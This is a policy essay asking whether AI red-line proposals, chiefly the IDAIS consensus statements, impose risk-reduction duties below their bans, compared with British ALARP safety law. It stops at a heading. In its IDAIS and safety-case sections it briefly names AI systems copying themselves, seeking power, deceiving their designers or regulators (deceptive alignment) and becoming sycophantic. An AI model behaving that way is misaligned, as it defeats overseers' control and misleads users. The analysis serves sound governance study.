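# Whether AI red-line proposals set their prohibitions within wider risk management

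## The objection to red lines, the proponents' reply and how to test it

An AI red line is a prohibition on a use or behaviour of artificial intelligence that its proponents consider unacceptable in all circumstances. The best-known legal examples are in the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI practices into tiers of risk and bans those in the highest tier. Companies also set red lines in their usage policies and contracts. Scientists and campaigners want governments to agree on a set that would apply everywhere. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings among leading AI scientists called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), proposed such lines. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, seeks an international agreement by the end of 2026.

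Critics object that a short list of bans makes everything it doesn't ban look permitted. Proponents reply that they always meant the list to be part of a wider system for managing risk. We can test this reply by checking whether the proposals, and the laws they cite as models, require anything of systems that cross no red line.

### Two kinds of prohibition

A use-based prohibition forbids people from using AI for a particular purpose. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article by supporters of red lines on the OECD's AI policy site, gives mass surveillance in public spaces as an example. The ban applies to anyone who would deploy software for that purpose, though the software itself may still be able to track a crowd.

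A behaviour-based prohibition forbids systems that can or will do a certain thing, whatever their users want. The same article's example is help with biological weapons. The developer must build the system so that it refuses every such request, including attempts to trick it past its safeguards (jailbreaking).

Whether a red line prohibits a use or a behaviour affects when the law steps in. The World Economic Forum article *AI red lines*, to which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of a Forum council on AI contributed, expects regulators to police use mainly through penalties after the fact. For behaviour, it adds requirements that apply before release, such as licensing, certification or design rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that prohibitions in those jurisdictions mostly concern how people use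 general-purpose AI, while the international debate is largely about what models can do. A ban on one use doesn't restrict the system itself or any other use of it. If the ban is on a behaviour, people can still use a system that passes the test however they like, as far as that ban is concerned.

### The objection

Critics worry that readers will take a list of AI bans to permit whatever it leaves out. Lawyers call this inference *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, to name one thing is to exclude the other. When a statute lists five forbidden acts, a reader may fairly conclude that the legislature considered a sixth and chose not to forbid it. A company's compliance department will read a list of AI bans the same way, and a regulator with a small staff will concentrate on enforcing the list. There is also a political risk that governments, after spending years negotiating a few extreme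 prohibitions, could claim to have dealt with AI. The objection therefore makes two claims, one about what a list implies and one about where it directs attention, and they need different evidence.

The dispute over emotion recognition, software that claims to infer people's feelings from their faces or voices, is the clearest example of how a risk rating can signal approval. The draft EU AI Act did not ban emotion recognition and rated most of it "low or minimal" risk, so developers would only have had to tell people they were dealing with such a system. While the Act was still being negotiated, Vidushi Marda of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and Ella Jakubowska of the digital-rights network EDRi argued that this rating legitimised a technology with no sound scientific basis and might even encourage its spread. The final Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education,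 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*.

On Marda and Jakubowska's account, the weak duty that applied instead of a ban legitimised the technology as much as the lack of a ban did. They still proposed a longer list of prohibitions, because they think the technology cannot do what its sellers claim and no safeguard would fix that.

The claim about attention comes mainly from writers on military AI. In February 2026 the American AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. The Department insisted on being allowed "any lawful use". In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) credited the company with going further than its competitors but called its limits "quite minimal". They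 pointed out that the surveillance limit presumably permits mass surveillance of non-Americans, and that the weapons limit may permit targeting software that stops short of full autonomy.

By August the criticism had become harsher. Dorsey (2026) argues in *Testing the Limits*, written with a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, that company red lines "set a remarkably low bar" and draw attention away from the decision-support tools that the same companies are now helping to build. These tools help armed forces find, rank and validate targets, with a person nominally in charge. Villar (2026) argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that a line against unsupervised weapons suggests that a human who authorises the strike is the main safeguard. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that talk of the companies' red lines obscures a different problem, which is that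 generative models fabricate outputs and are too inaccurate for targeting at all.

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes a similar narrowing at the United Nations, where talks on autonomous weapons have historically focused on systems that select and engage targets without further human intervention. Some participants argue that decision-support software raises much the same concerns. This is consistent with the objection but doesn't prove it, because states that rely on targeting software may have their own reasons to keep it off the agenda, regardless of red lines.

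Most of these critics are writing about a company's contract terms or a draft European law, so extending their objection to an international list is an inference. The closest to a direct criticism of the Global Call is a short Gizmodo news item, *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something*, which mocks its supporters for settling on extreme cases that everyone dislikes instead of setting out how AI may operate. The objection is a plausible argument about incentives, but there is little evidence of effects on conduct. Marda and Jakubowska reason from a draft law and Dorsey and colleagues from a dispute over contract terms, and neither piece documents a firm that built something because a list had left it out.

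The proponents' own account of what makes a good red line strengthens the objection. The World Economic Forum article wants the forbidden behaviour to be clear enough to measure, obviously unacceptable, and the same in every place and period. It acknowledges that some of its candidates fall short. Countries protect different groups from discrimination, for instance, and define defamation differently. A list that kept strictly to these criteria would therefore tend to drop the ordinary, contested harms and keep the extreme ones. Precision makes a red line enforceable, but it also leaves more harms outside the line. One of the AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) saw the same tension in red lines against AI that automates AI research, where a more concrete line has a looser connection to the danger that prompted it.

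### Critics who want better lines

Other critics of red lines make a different complaint from Dorsey and Villar's. In *Smokey, This Is Not 'Nam, or Already Over the Red Line*, David Manheim reviews earlier proposed lines on chemical weapons, AI agents with free access to the internet and systems that copy themselves. He argues that in each case the capability arrived, or came close, and people argued about definitions while companies kept deploying. He adds that each ignored line weakens the next. But he does not oppose prohibition itself, writing that "red lines are great - if, and only if, they have force behind them."

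Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supports Anthropic's right to set limits but objects that nobody can tell what the limits mean. "Mass surveillance" is not a term in American surveillance law, and it could cover a camera at the Pentagon's door or a database of disease cases. He would define it as the covert collection of bulk data on Americans, which would narrow the red line in some ways and widen it in others. Several of the interviewed AI researchers also raised concerns about definitions and timing, since governments could hold back useful work by drawing a line too early.

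If every red line were precise, well timed and perfectly enforced, Manheim and Wittes would have what they asked for, but Dorsey's complaint would remain because the targeting tools that worry her would still be lawful. On her view, better enforcement might even make things worse by making lawful uses look more respectable. The rest of the argument depends on her kind of objection.

### The reply

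Proponents accept the objection's premise that red lines do not address every AI risk. The OECD.AI article calls them "not a complete solution for all AI risks" and describes global lines as a minimum baseline. The World Economic Forum article says its lines are not meant to cover every undesirable behaviour and presents them as a starting point.

Both articles also argue, more ambitiously, that red lines, if taken seriously, would change how developers build AI systems as well as forbid particular acts. The OECD.AI proposal puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to present a safety case before release. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system will stay within the line. The article says of the makers of today's large language models that "probably they cannot" do this, because nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough. Developers who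 fail would have to build something else. The World Economic Forum article also argues that compliance should be hard, so that the lines raise standards of safety engineering in general. It calls for safeguards "well beyond simple output filters", including monitoring of the whole system, rigorous testing and enforceable accountability.

This is the proponents' best answer. If a regulator demanded such proof, even a ban on a handful of behaviours would set a high bar, because it would keep most current chatbots off the market, including harmless ones. But the answer depends on how strict the proof must be. A regulator that accepted a battery of tests instead would let systems that passed go on sale without having to show anything more.

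The OECD.AI article contains less about wider risk management than its disclaimer suggests. Shared technical standards, incident reporting and emergency plans appear near the end, as cooperation for which red lines "would lay the groundwork". Much of the regime would therefore come after the red lines, and the critics are worried about the period when the bans exist and the rest does not. The article also recommends defining what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then shrinking the grey area between them until the remaining ambiguity is negligible. This is a sensible way to define one prohibition, but it would be a poor model for regulation as a whole, because risk managers also try to reduce the risks within that grey area.

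Not every supporter of bans follows this order. Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, describe frameworks that place obligations on developers and deployers throughout a system's life and, in some instances, prohibit a system altogether. In their view, the power to prohibit makes the other duties effective, because an impact assessment has no real consequence unless one possible outcome is "no go". On this view, the bans and the duties have to be introduced together.

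Proponents can also point to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Red lines are one of nine entries in its table of practices for mitigating risk, alongside measures such as user vetting, continuous monitoring and staged release. The report notes that red lines are difficult to agree on and enforce. Since every safeguard has flaws, it favours defence in depth, which means combining independent safeguards so that one can stop what another lets through. It compares this to managing infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail some of the time but together cut the risk substantially.

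The report supports the reply less than it first appears to. It shows that other practices exist, but it makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves open whether anyone who proposes a red line also proposes to require them. It finds that most risk management of this kind remains voluntary. Developers decide which risks are acceptable, and there is no established way to validate those decisions before release. Layered defences can also be narrow, with every layer protecting the same red line. For example, the report cites control over the laboratory materials needed for a biological attack, which would protect the same line as a model's refusals and the vetting of its users.

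### Guarding measures and duties below the line

A guarding measure is a requirement meant to keep systems from crossing a red line. A duty below the line is a requirement to reduce or manage risk, and it applies whether or not a system comes near a red line.

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that reminds people to take their medicines and answers questions about them. Before release, the company tests whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, which would cross a red line, and finds that it cannot. But the chatbot sometimes tells elderly users to take a double dose after missing one. This error crosses no red line, and even a much more rigorous weapons test would not catch it. A law that required the company to look for such errors, reduce them and report the serious ones would impose a duty below the red line.

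One way to tell them apart is to remove the prohibition and see which requirements still have a purpose. Without the ban on bioweapon assistance, the test loses its legal purpose, but the duty to protect patients still applies. This also helps to classify requirements that take effect early. Some frameworks set an early-warning threshold, a level of capability short of the red line at which stricter checks begin. These checks may start long before any danger, but they do no more than guard the line if their sole purpose is to stop the model from reaching it. Monitoring and incident reporting can belong to either group, depending on what a company has to look for. IDAIS's demand that developers demonstrate that their systems will not cross red lines is a guarding measure, however heavy the burden.

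The proponents' reply needs duties below the line. Guarding measures, even very good ones, leave the critics' point where it was. For any proposal, law or company framework, four questions show how much of the reply it can bear:

1. Is there a duty below the line at all? A text that asks only for tests of forbidden capabilities has none.
2. Is it binding? A court or regulator can enforce binding law. Nobody can enforce soft law, such as guidance, declarations and voluntary codes, in that way.
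3. Can anyone check compliance and punish a breach? A duty may sit in a statute and still have no start date, or no authority with the staff and access to find out what a company is doing.
4. Does it require more than a pass mark? Some rules set a fixed standard and ask for nothing further once a system meets it, which recreates the critics' problem at a lower level, since whatever clears the standard now looks fine. Other rules oblige the company to keep working on the residual risk, the risk that remains after it has applied its safeguards.

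## How safety regulation requires risk to be reduced beneath an upper limit

Under British safety law, employers may not impose risks above a certain level, and they must keep reducing risks below that level until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Regulators call this second duty ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Together, the limit and the duty are the most developed version of the arrangement that the proponents' reply depends on. Some AI researchers have looked at using ALARP for the most capable models.

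### From a mine roadway to three regions of risk

The ALARP test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine roadway. Lord Justice Asquith held that the mine owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. The owner could leave out a safeguard only by proving a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the sacrifice far outweighing the risk. A safeguard was therefore still compulsory if the sacrifice only somewhat outweighed the risk. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces British workplace safety law, still calls this the key case in its guidance for inspectors.

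The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 made the test part of the criminal law. Employers must protect their workers, and members of the public affected by their work, "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE expects employers to deal with any reasonably foreseeable cause of harm, so they cannot assume a hazard is permitted just because no regulation mentions it.

The Act did not specify how much risk would be too much. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, the inspector at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), which distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. Accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it is, while tolerating it means living with it for the sake of some benefit, on the understanding that someone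 is controlling it and will reduce it further when possible.

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme from nuclear power to workplace hazards in general. It divides risks into three regions and gives figures for the boundaries between them for risks of death.

| Region | Annual risk of death to an individual | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, save in exceptional cases |
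| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in 1 million | Reduce the risk until further cuts would be grossly disproportionate, and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Keep the risk low and still take any reasonably practicable measure, though inspectors will seldom ask for more |

HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if it is estimated to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. It also warns that all these figures are guidelines to interpret with common sense. Companies widely use them to set their own targets, according to *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, safety consultants who criticise the practice.

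Employers cannot use cost to justify exceeding the upper limit. The nuclear paper says that they must meet the basic standard for the more serious risks even if doing so puts them out of business. Once they have met it, they must still reduce the risk further, but they may take cost into account. Unlike a simple pass mark, the regime HSE described for radioactive materials, asbestos and lead sets a maximum exposure and then requires each employer to do better, "not just to stick at the level which is regarded as just tolerable".

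HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite" in practice. In 1999/2000 the annual death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 14,600 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,400 in construction. Death rates in some of Britain's most dangerous industries were thus less than a tenth of the limit for workers, so a regulator with only the upper limit would have had very little to enforce. These figures do not prove that the ALARP duty made the industries safer, since technology was also improving and HSE had derived the limits from the activities that are hardest to control.

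Outright bans on a substance or process are also rare. HSE gives the example of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen. It turns readily to vapour, which made exposure so hard to control that the government banned its manufacture and use. Another example is a long-standing ban on certain lead glazes in pottery. These bans are the closest British equivalents of an AI red line, because they prohibit a specific thing instead of limiting the amount of risk. But the general duty still applies to a manufacturer who uses a carcinogen that isn't banned.

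### Gross disproportion in numbers

To compare a safeguard's cost with its benefit, HSE needs a value for preventing a death. Its benchmark in 2001 was about £1 million, or twice that for deaths from cancer. The figure is not the price of anyone's life. It means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. An employer may then refuse a safeguard only if

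*C* > *F* × *D* × *V*

where *C* is the safeguard's cost, *D* the number of deaths it can be expected to avert, *V* the value of preventing a death, and *F* a disproportion factor greater than one.

Suppose a chemical plant has ten workers and one serious hazard, an explosion that would kill them all. Engineers put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 2,000 a year. If we treat the workers as always present, each one's risk of death is half the permitted maximum, so the plant may operate. An automatic shut-off valve would lower the chance of an explosion to 1 in 10,000 a year and cost £250,000 over its 25-year life.

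The valve reduces the annual chance of an explosion by 0.0004. With ten lives at stake over 25 years, it averts 0.1 expected deaths (0.0004 × 10 × 25), a benefit worth £100,000 at £1 million per death. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the valve because it costs £250,000. With a disproportion factor of 3, however, the company must be willing to spend up to £300,000, so it has to fit the valve.

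The company then has to consider further ways to reduce the risk. Suppose a second valve would cost £400,000 and halve the remaining chance of an explosion. It would avert 0.0125 expected deaths, a benefit valued at £12,500. Even if the company had to spend up to 10 times the value of the benefit, its limit would be £125,000, so it may decline to fit the valve, at least until a cheaper one is available.

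The factors of 3 and 10 are only illustrations, and the calculations do not discount future costs and benefits. HSE has no formula for the factor, but expects it to rise with the level of risk and employers to justify the one they use in the circumstances of the case. HSE is stricter about costs, treating an employer's inability to afford a safeguard as irrelevant and requiring any savings from the safeguard to be deducted from its cost. Where several options pass the test, the employer must choose the one that leaves the least residual risk, even if another is much cheaper and nearly as good.

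Most employers never do this calculation. They follow established good practice, for which someone has already weighed cost against risk, and inspectors mostly check whether they have followed it. HSE cautions that a practice is not good merely because the whole industry follows it, and that good practice can go out of date when new technology makes a higher standard practicable.

The European Commission challenged the British test at the European Court of Justice. It argued that a 1989 directive made employers responsible for workers' safety with only narrow exceptions, and that "so far as is reasonably practicable" was not one of them. In 2007 the Court dismissed the action (Case C-127/05). It held that the directive did not impose liability without fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the British wording fell short of what the directive required. The United Kingdom could therefore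 keep the qualification, which allows a binding safety duty to take account of cost.

### Who checks the employer's judgement

An ALARP duty lets the company that creates the risk make the first judgement, so the duty's effect depends heavily on who can overrule that judgement. In the nuclear industry, the regulator had extensive powers to do so. As HSE described the system in 1992, an operator needed a licence before building and had to produce a safety case that satisfied the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate. The inspectorate could attach conditions, require its consent for particular operations and order changes. Operators shut down each power reactor periodically for inspection and could not restart it without permission.

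Periodic reviews also compared old reactors with modern standards. An operator whose plant fell short had to make all reasonably practicable improvements and justify continuing to operate without the rest. HSE expected that every owner would eventually have to close its plant, or would choose to close it to avoid the expense. Britain's present nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), still treats the tolerability of risk as central to its decisions.

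Most workplaces need no such licence. Their employers assess the risks themselves. If an inspector later disagrees and takes an employer to court, the employer has to prove that a missing safeguard was not reasonably practicable. HSE treats licensing and compulsory safety cases as a last resort because they use so many resources.

### Proposals to carry the duty over to AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) is an early account of how AI developers might borrow from these industries. It distinguishes risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards whatever the estimated chance of harm. A risk threshold could, for example, state how far a model may raise the chance that a terrorist obtains a biological weapon. The paper presents ALARP as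 one rule for the zone between two risk thresholds, and notes complaints that it is vague, makes companies too cautious and stifles innovation.

Its more modest recommendation for now is that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. That is sensible, but it gives up the part of the British design that matters most here, the requirement to keep reducing risk below the upper limit. If a model stays under a capability threshold, the threshold gives its developer no reason to reduce the remaining risk.

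Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, come closer to recommending ALARP itself. They object that frontier AI developers tend to write safety cases at the end of development, arguing that a model is safe to release because tests have found nothing dangerous. They point out that aerospace engineers judge an aircraft safe based on decisions made throughout its design, rather than on the absence of crashes in testing. A safety case in this older sense records the hazards from the start of development to retirement, what the company did to remove or reduce each one, and why it accepted the residual risk.

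A safety case of this kind could support duties below the line, because it can cover any hazard on the list. The three authors recognise that misaligned models may cause harm well short of catastrophe. But their worked example starts from the goal of avoiding catastrophic impact and covers only two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model conceals aims that its developers did not intend. In the terms of the proponents' reply, the example is still a guarding measure, though more thorough than a test before release.

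In another example, a developer trains a model on human feedback so that it refuses to help with weapons. The same training can make the model sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer may choose to accept this side effect. Under a true ALARP duty, the developer would have to work on the sycophancy too. When a safeguard creates a different hazard, HSE requires the employer to reduce the new risk as low as reasonably practicable. For instance, scaffolders who put up screens to protect passers-by risk falling, and their employer must deal with that risk separately.

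### Risks that nobody can measure

The calculation for the chemical plant needed a probability, but for AI there is often no credible one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to explain why. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can break a system into parts, list the ways each can fail, and combine the probabilities, provided they can specify the failures in advance. This method is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because the model operates in open-ended settings, its reasoning is opaque, and its output may look right when it is wrong.

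The paper compares two ways of producing estimates anyway, one based on scenarios and the other on Bayesian networks. These networks represent how the chance of each event depends on the events before it, and analysts can update them with new evidence. Experts still have to supply many of the numbers and find it hard to calibrate them well. Even the list of hazards is uncertain. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Since ALARP covers only what is reasonably foreseeable, a developer that had never looked for a misuse could try to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

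British regulators have never depended on numbers as much as the worked example suggests, which partly answers the objection. HSE proposed numerical limits only for risks of death. When the likelihood of an event is highly uncertain, HSE assumes that the event will happen and concentrates on the consequences. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* says that the three regions apply whether or not anyone can quantify the risk. Feakins and colleagues likewise say that safety engineers accept qualitative arguments. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires only that the residual risk of a high-risk system be "judged to be acceptable".

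A qualitative ALARP argument can be quite demanding. The maker of the medicines chatbot with the double-dose error may not know how many people the error will hurt, but it can still compare remedies. If the software could copy dosage instructions from the approved leaflet instead of composing them, and an engineer could make the change in a week, the maker would have no excuse for leaving it out. Retraining the model from scratch to fix the same error might well be disproportionate. The comparison requires only a rough idea of how much work each remedy takes and how serious each error is.

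It is harder to find a substitute in AI for established good practice, which most British employers can follow instead of having to argue that they have reduced risk far enough. Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI lacks the settled regulations and standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. Ziosi and colleagues add that the practices now emerging among AI developers are often out of step with established risk management, or may even undermine it. Given HSE's warning about industry-wide habits, an AI regulator could not simply adopt whatever the leading companies already do. Without good practice to compare it with, a qualitative argument can become "paper safety", safety engineers' term for a well-written document that justifies a decision the company has already made.

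### Harm without an upper bound

The usual formula for risk, probability times severity, fails when an AI system might cause human extinction. Feakins and colleagues observe that even a negligible chance of extinction would seem to make the risk infinite. They propose reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which lets a developer stop once the effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

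It is not clear that this works. If the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability also counts as an infinite benefit in the ALARP calculation, so no cost can be disproportionate to it. The developer would have to adopt every safeguard that helped at all, including not building the system.

Counting only people now alive makes the sum finite but not much more useful. With 8 billion people and HSE's 2001 value of £1 million per life, a safeguard that cut the probability of extinction by one in a million would be worth £8 billion before any disproportion factor. If it cut the probability by one in a billion, it would be worth £8 million. Nobody can say which estimate is more accurate, so a developer could choose the one it preferred. Established industries also lack a common standard for large disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual frequency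 of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

Under the British framework, HSE also recognises that some consequences may be too extreme to countenance "however small the likelihood", and it treats those risks as unacceptable instead of weighing them against cost. AI red lines follow similar reasoning. Jackson and colleagues trace them to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which are based on the view that some risks should be prohibited rather than managed.

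This suggests that red lines would cover extinction and mass-casualty weapons, leaving ALARP to deal with harms on a finite scale, such as fraud, medical errors and discrimination. These harms also happen often enough for companies to collect data on them. Unbounded severity is therefore a much weaker objection to using ALARP beneath red lines than to using it in place of them. However, research has concentrated on the most severe harms. Jackson and colleagues cover only catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control, and leave out algorithmic bias and lost jobs.

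### Costs that only the developer knows

HSE's inspectors can challenge an employer's figures because they know what other companies do and what other designs are possible. Usually only the developer of a frontier model knows what a month's delay or a more cautious version would cost. HSE allows employers to count lost productivity and temporary shutdowns as part of the sacrifice. A developer could argue by analogy for counting the revenue lost by releasing a model late, and that revenue might outweigh the benefit of almost any safeguard.

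The developer also helps estimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give developers an incentive to produce low estimates, and that uncertainty makes this easy. They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use a range of outside assessors. A company could also split a scenario into steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and give each step to a different assessor so that no single person controls the result.

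Under the rule in *Edwards*, the burden of proof is on the developer, so one that could not substantiate its costs would have failed to show gross disproportion and would have to adopt the safeguard. But ALARP gives a regulator less power over the basic choice of technology. HSE says it could not reject a design if the very essence of a business would be impossible without it, and could only ask how to make that design safer. It expects such cases to be rare. An AI company might claim that building large general-purpose models is its essence. In that case, ALARP alone would not force the company to build something else, whereas the OECD.AI article expresses the hope that red lines would.

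Finally, it is unclear who would enforce the duty. A frontier developer in Britain or the United States needs no equivalent of a nuclear site licence, and no inspectorate has to agree when it accepts a residual risk. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The lack of a licensing regulator matters most for the worst hazards, where a penalty after the event would come too late. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice should be regulated like an ordinary British workplace, which needs no licence but where the employer has to justify a missing safeguard to an inspector and, if necessary, a court. This would still require a statute creating the duty and inspectors who understood AI development well enough to dispute a company's account of what a safeguard costs.

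## What the IDAIS statements require short of their red lines

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), scientists from China and the West draft joint statements on the dangers of advanced AI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. Four more followed, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026.

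The IDAIS statements are not binding. Their signatories, mostly academics with some former officials and company executives, can only urge governments and developers to act. But the statements are good evidence of what supporters of red lines want. If the scientists who drew up the Beijing list of red lines also asked for duties on systems that cross none of them, the proponents' reply is supported by their own proposals.

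### The Beijing lines and the demands around them

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter on Chinese policy, 24 people signed the Beijing statement in March 2024. In it, IDAIS proposed five red lines:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
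- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it can or will cross one of the other four lines.

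All five red lines are behaviour-based. The ban on deception is a safeguard for the other four, written as a red line, because it covers only lies about them. It would not apply to a chatbot that misled pensioners about their savings.

The signatories called the list "non-exhaustive" and promised to add to it. This partly answers the lawyers' inference that whatever a list omits is allowed, since nobody can claim that the signatories considered every other behaviour and approved it. But promising more red lines does not impose any duty on systems that cross none. We can look for such duties by checking what the other demands would still require without the five red lines.

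| Beijing demand | What remains without the five lines |
|---|---|
| Registration of models and training runs above set levels of computing power or capability | Most of it: governments would still learn which advanced models exist on their territory |
| National rules, aligned worldwide, to prevent crossings | Nothing |
| Access to global markets only where national rules pass an international audit | Nothing |
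| Methods to test for the forbidden behaviours, ready before the danger is real | Nothing |
| Convincing proof from developers that systems will not cross the lines | Nothing |
| Controls on the most dangerous technologies, with broad access to AI's benefits | The general aim |
| At least one third of AI research and development budgets for safety | All of it |
| Visiting-researcher programmes, conferences and other scientific exchange | All of it |

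The most strongly enforced demands in the IDAIS statements apply only to the red lines. Market access is the clearest example. International auditors would check whether a country's AI regulations met the global standard, and a country that failed would lose access to world markets. But the audit would cover only rules against the five red-line behaviours, so a country could pass without regulating anything else that AI does.

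Registration is required short of the red lines, but developers have to do little to comply, and registering a model doesn't make it safer. The signatories wanted registration to give governments "levers" to stop the distribution and operation of dangerous models, and a government could use those levers against dangers the red lines don't cover.

The budget demand is a better candidate for a duty short of the red lines, because it would apply even to a developer whose models were far from the five behaviours. But it covers only spending, so a company could devote the whole third to stopping its models from helping with biological weapons and still sell the medicines chatbot with its double-dose error. The signatories also made the demand as an appeal to developers and government funders, and did not ask for a law to enforce it.

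### What Venice added

The organisers convened the Venice meeting in September 2024 to work out how to enforce the Beijing lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The resulting text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), describes procedure in much more detail. It relies mainly on early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model "may cross or come close to crossing a red line". Developers of a model above such a threshold would have to submit a safety case before deployment, and states could require independent experts to approve that case before any further training or release.

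The signatories defined a safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. This is a very demanding standard, because people can rarely put a credible probability on harm from AI. "Safe" could mean that the developer has dealt with every serious hazard, including dosing errors, or only that the system will not cross red lines. The narrower reading fits better, because the same passage begins by requiring developers to show that their systems will not cross red lines "such as" Beijing's, and defines the thresholds by nearness to those lines. On that reading, the safety case is a way of guarding the red lines.

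Independent audits also depend mostly on the red lines. The signatories tied them to regular testing for "concerning capabilities", and without the red lines a government would have to decide afresh what auditors should look for. The auditors' access to a developer's staff, systems and records would, however, let them check its claims about almost anything.

The signatories expected advanced AI systems to interact with one another and with users in ways that produce risks nobody can predict. Developers cannot test for such risks in advance, which is a reason to monitor systems after deployment. The signatories suggested continuous automated checks on a model's behaviour, central databases of AI incidents, and reports on where critical systems have come to rely on AI. These three measures would be useful even if nothing were prohibited. The signatories also proposed checks that would safely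 shut down a model operating outside the environment its developer designed it for.

Incident reporting would also remain if the red lines were deleted, since people can report an accident whether or not it involves a forbidden behaviour. The contingency plans would remain in a narrower form, as preparations for severe incidents and catastrophes. Neither requires a developer to reduce a known, moderate risk. If a hospital reported three overdoses to the database, the developer would have met its obligations.

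The signatories went further by suggesting that states could give AI engineers an individual duty to protect the public interest, similar to the duties of doctors and lawyers. An engineer who knew about the dosing error would then have a professional reason to act on it, even if the model was harmless in every other respect. This is the closest the Venice text comes to a general duty short of the red lines, but it takes up half a sentence, as an example of how states might encourage ethical norms.

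### "Only limited testing and evaluation"

The Venice signatories also wrote that models below the early-warning thresholds "require only limited testing and evaluation". The magazine Noema printed a slightly different version of the sentence in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, but kept these words. They bear directly on the critics' objection because they describe what is required for models that are not close to a red line.

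A defender can read them as proportionate. Regulators have few experts, and having them examine a quantitative safety case for software that translates menus would waste their time. Britain's HSE also asks for little more once a risk is very small. The signatories were writing about catastrophes and may have left everyday harms to other laws. "Limited" still leaves some requirements, since they wanted states to mandate regular testing and independent audits before deployment, and added approval of safety cases for models above the thresholds.

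A critic can answer that the Venice tiers measure the wrong thing for this purpose, because they rank models by how near they are to a red line, whereas HSE's regions rank activities by the risk of death. The lowest Venice tier therefore includes any model that is bad at designing weapons, hacking, copying itself and the other things the red lines prohibit, however much harm it does in other ways. The Venice scheme also has no equivalent of the ALARP duty, which applies even in HSE's lowest region.

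The defender is probably right about what the signatories meant, but the proponents' reply depends more on what the scheme would allow, and the critic is right about that. The sentence would have been harmless if the signatories had said that low-capability models need only limited testing *for these capabilities*, and had added what developers of those models still owe their users. As it stands, a developer could cite it as expert support for doing very little.

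### One model at three levels of capability

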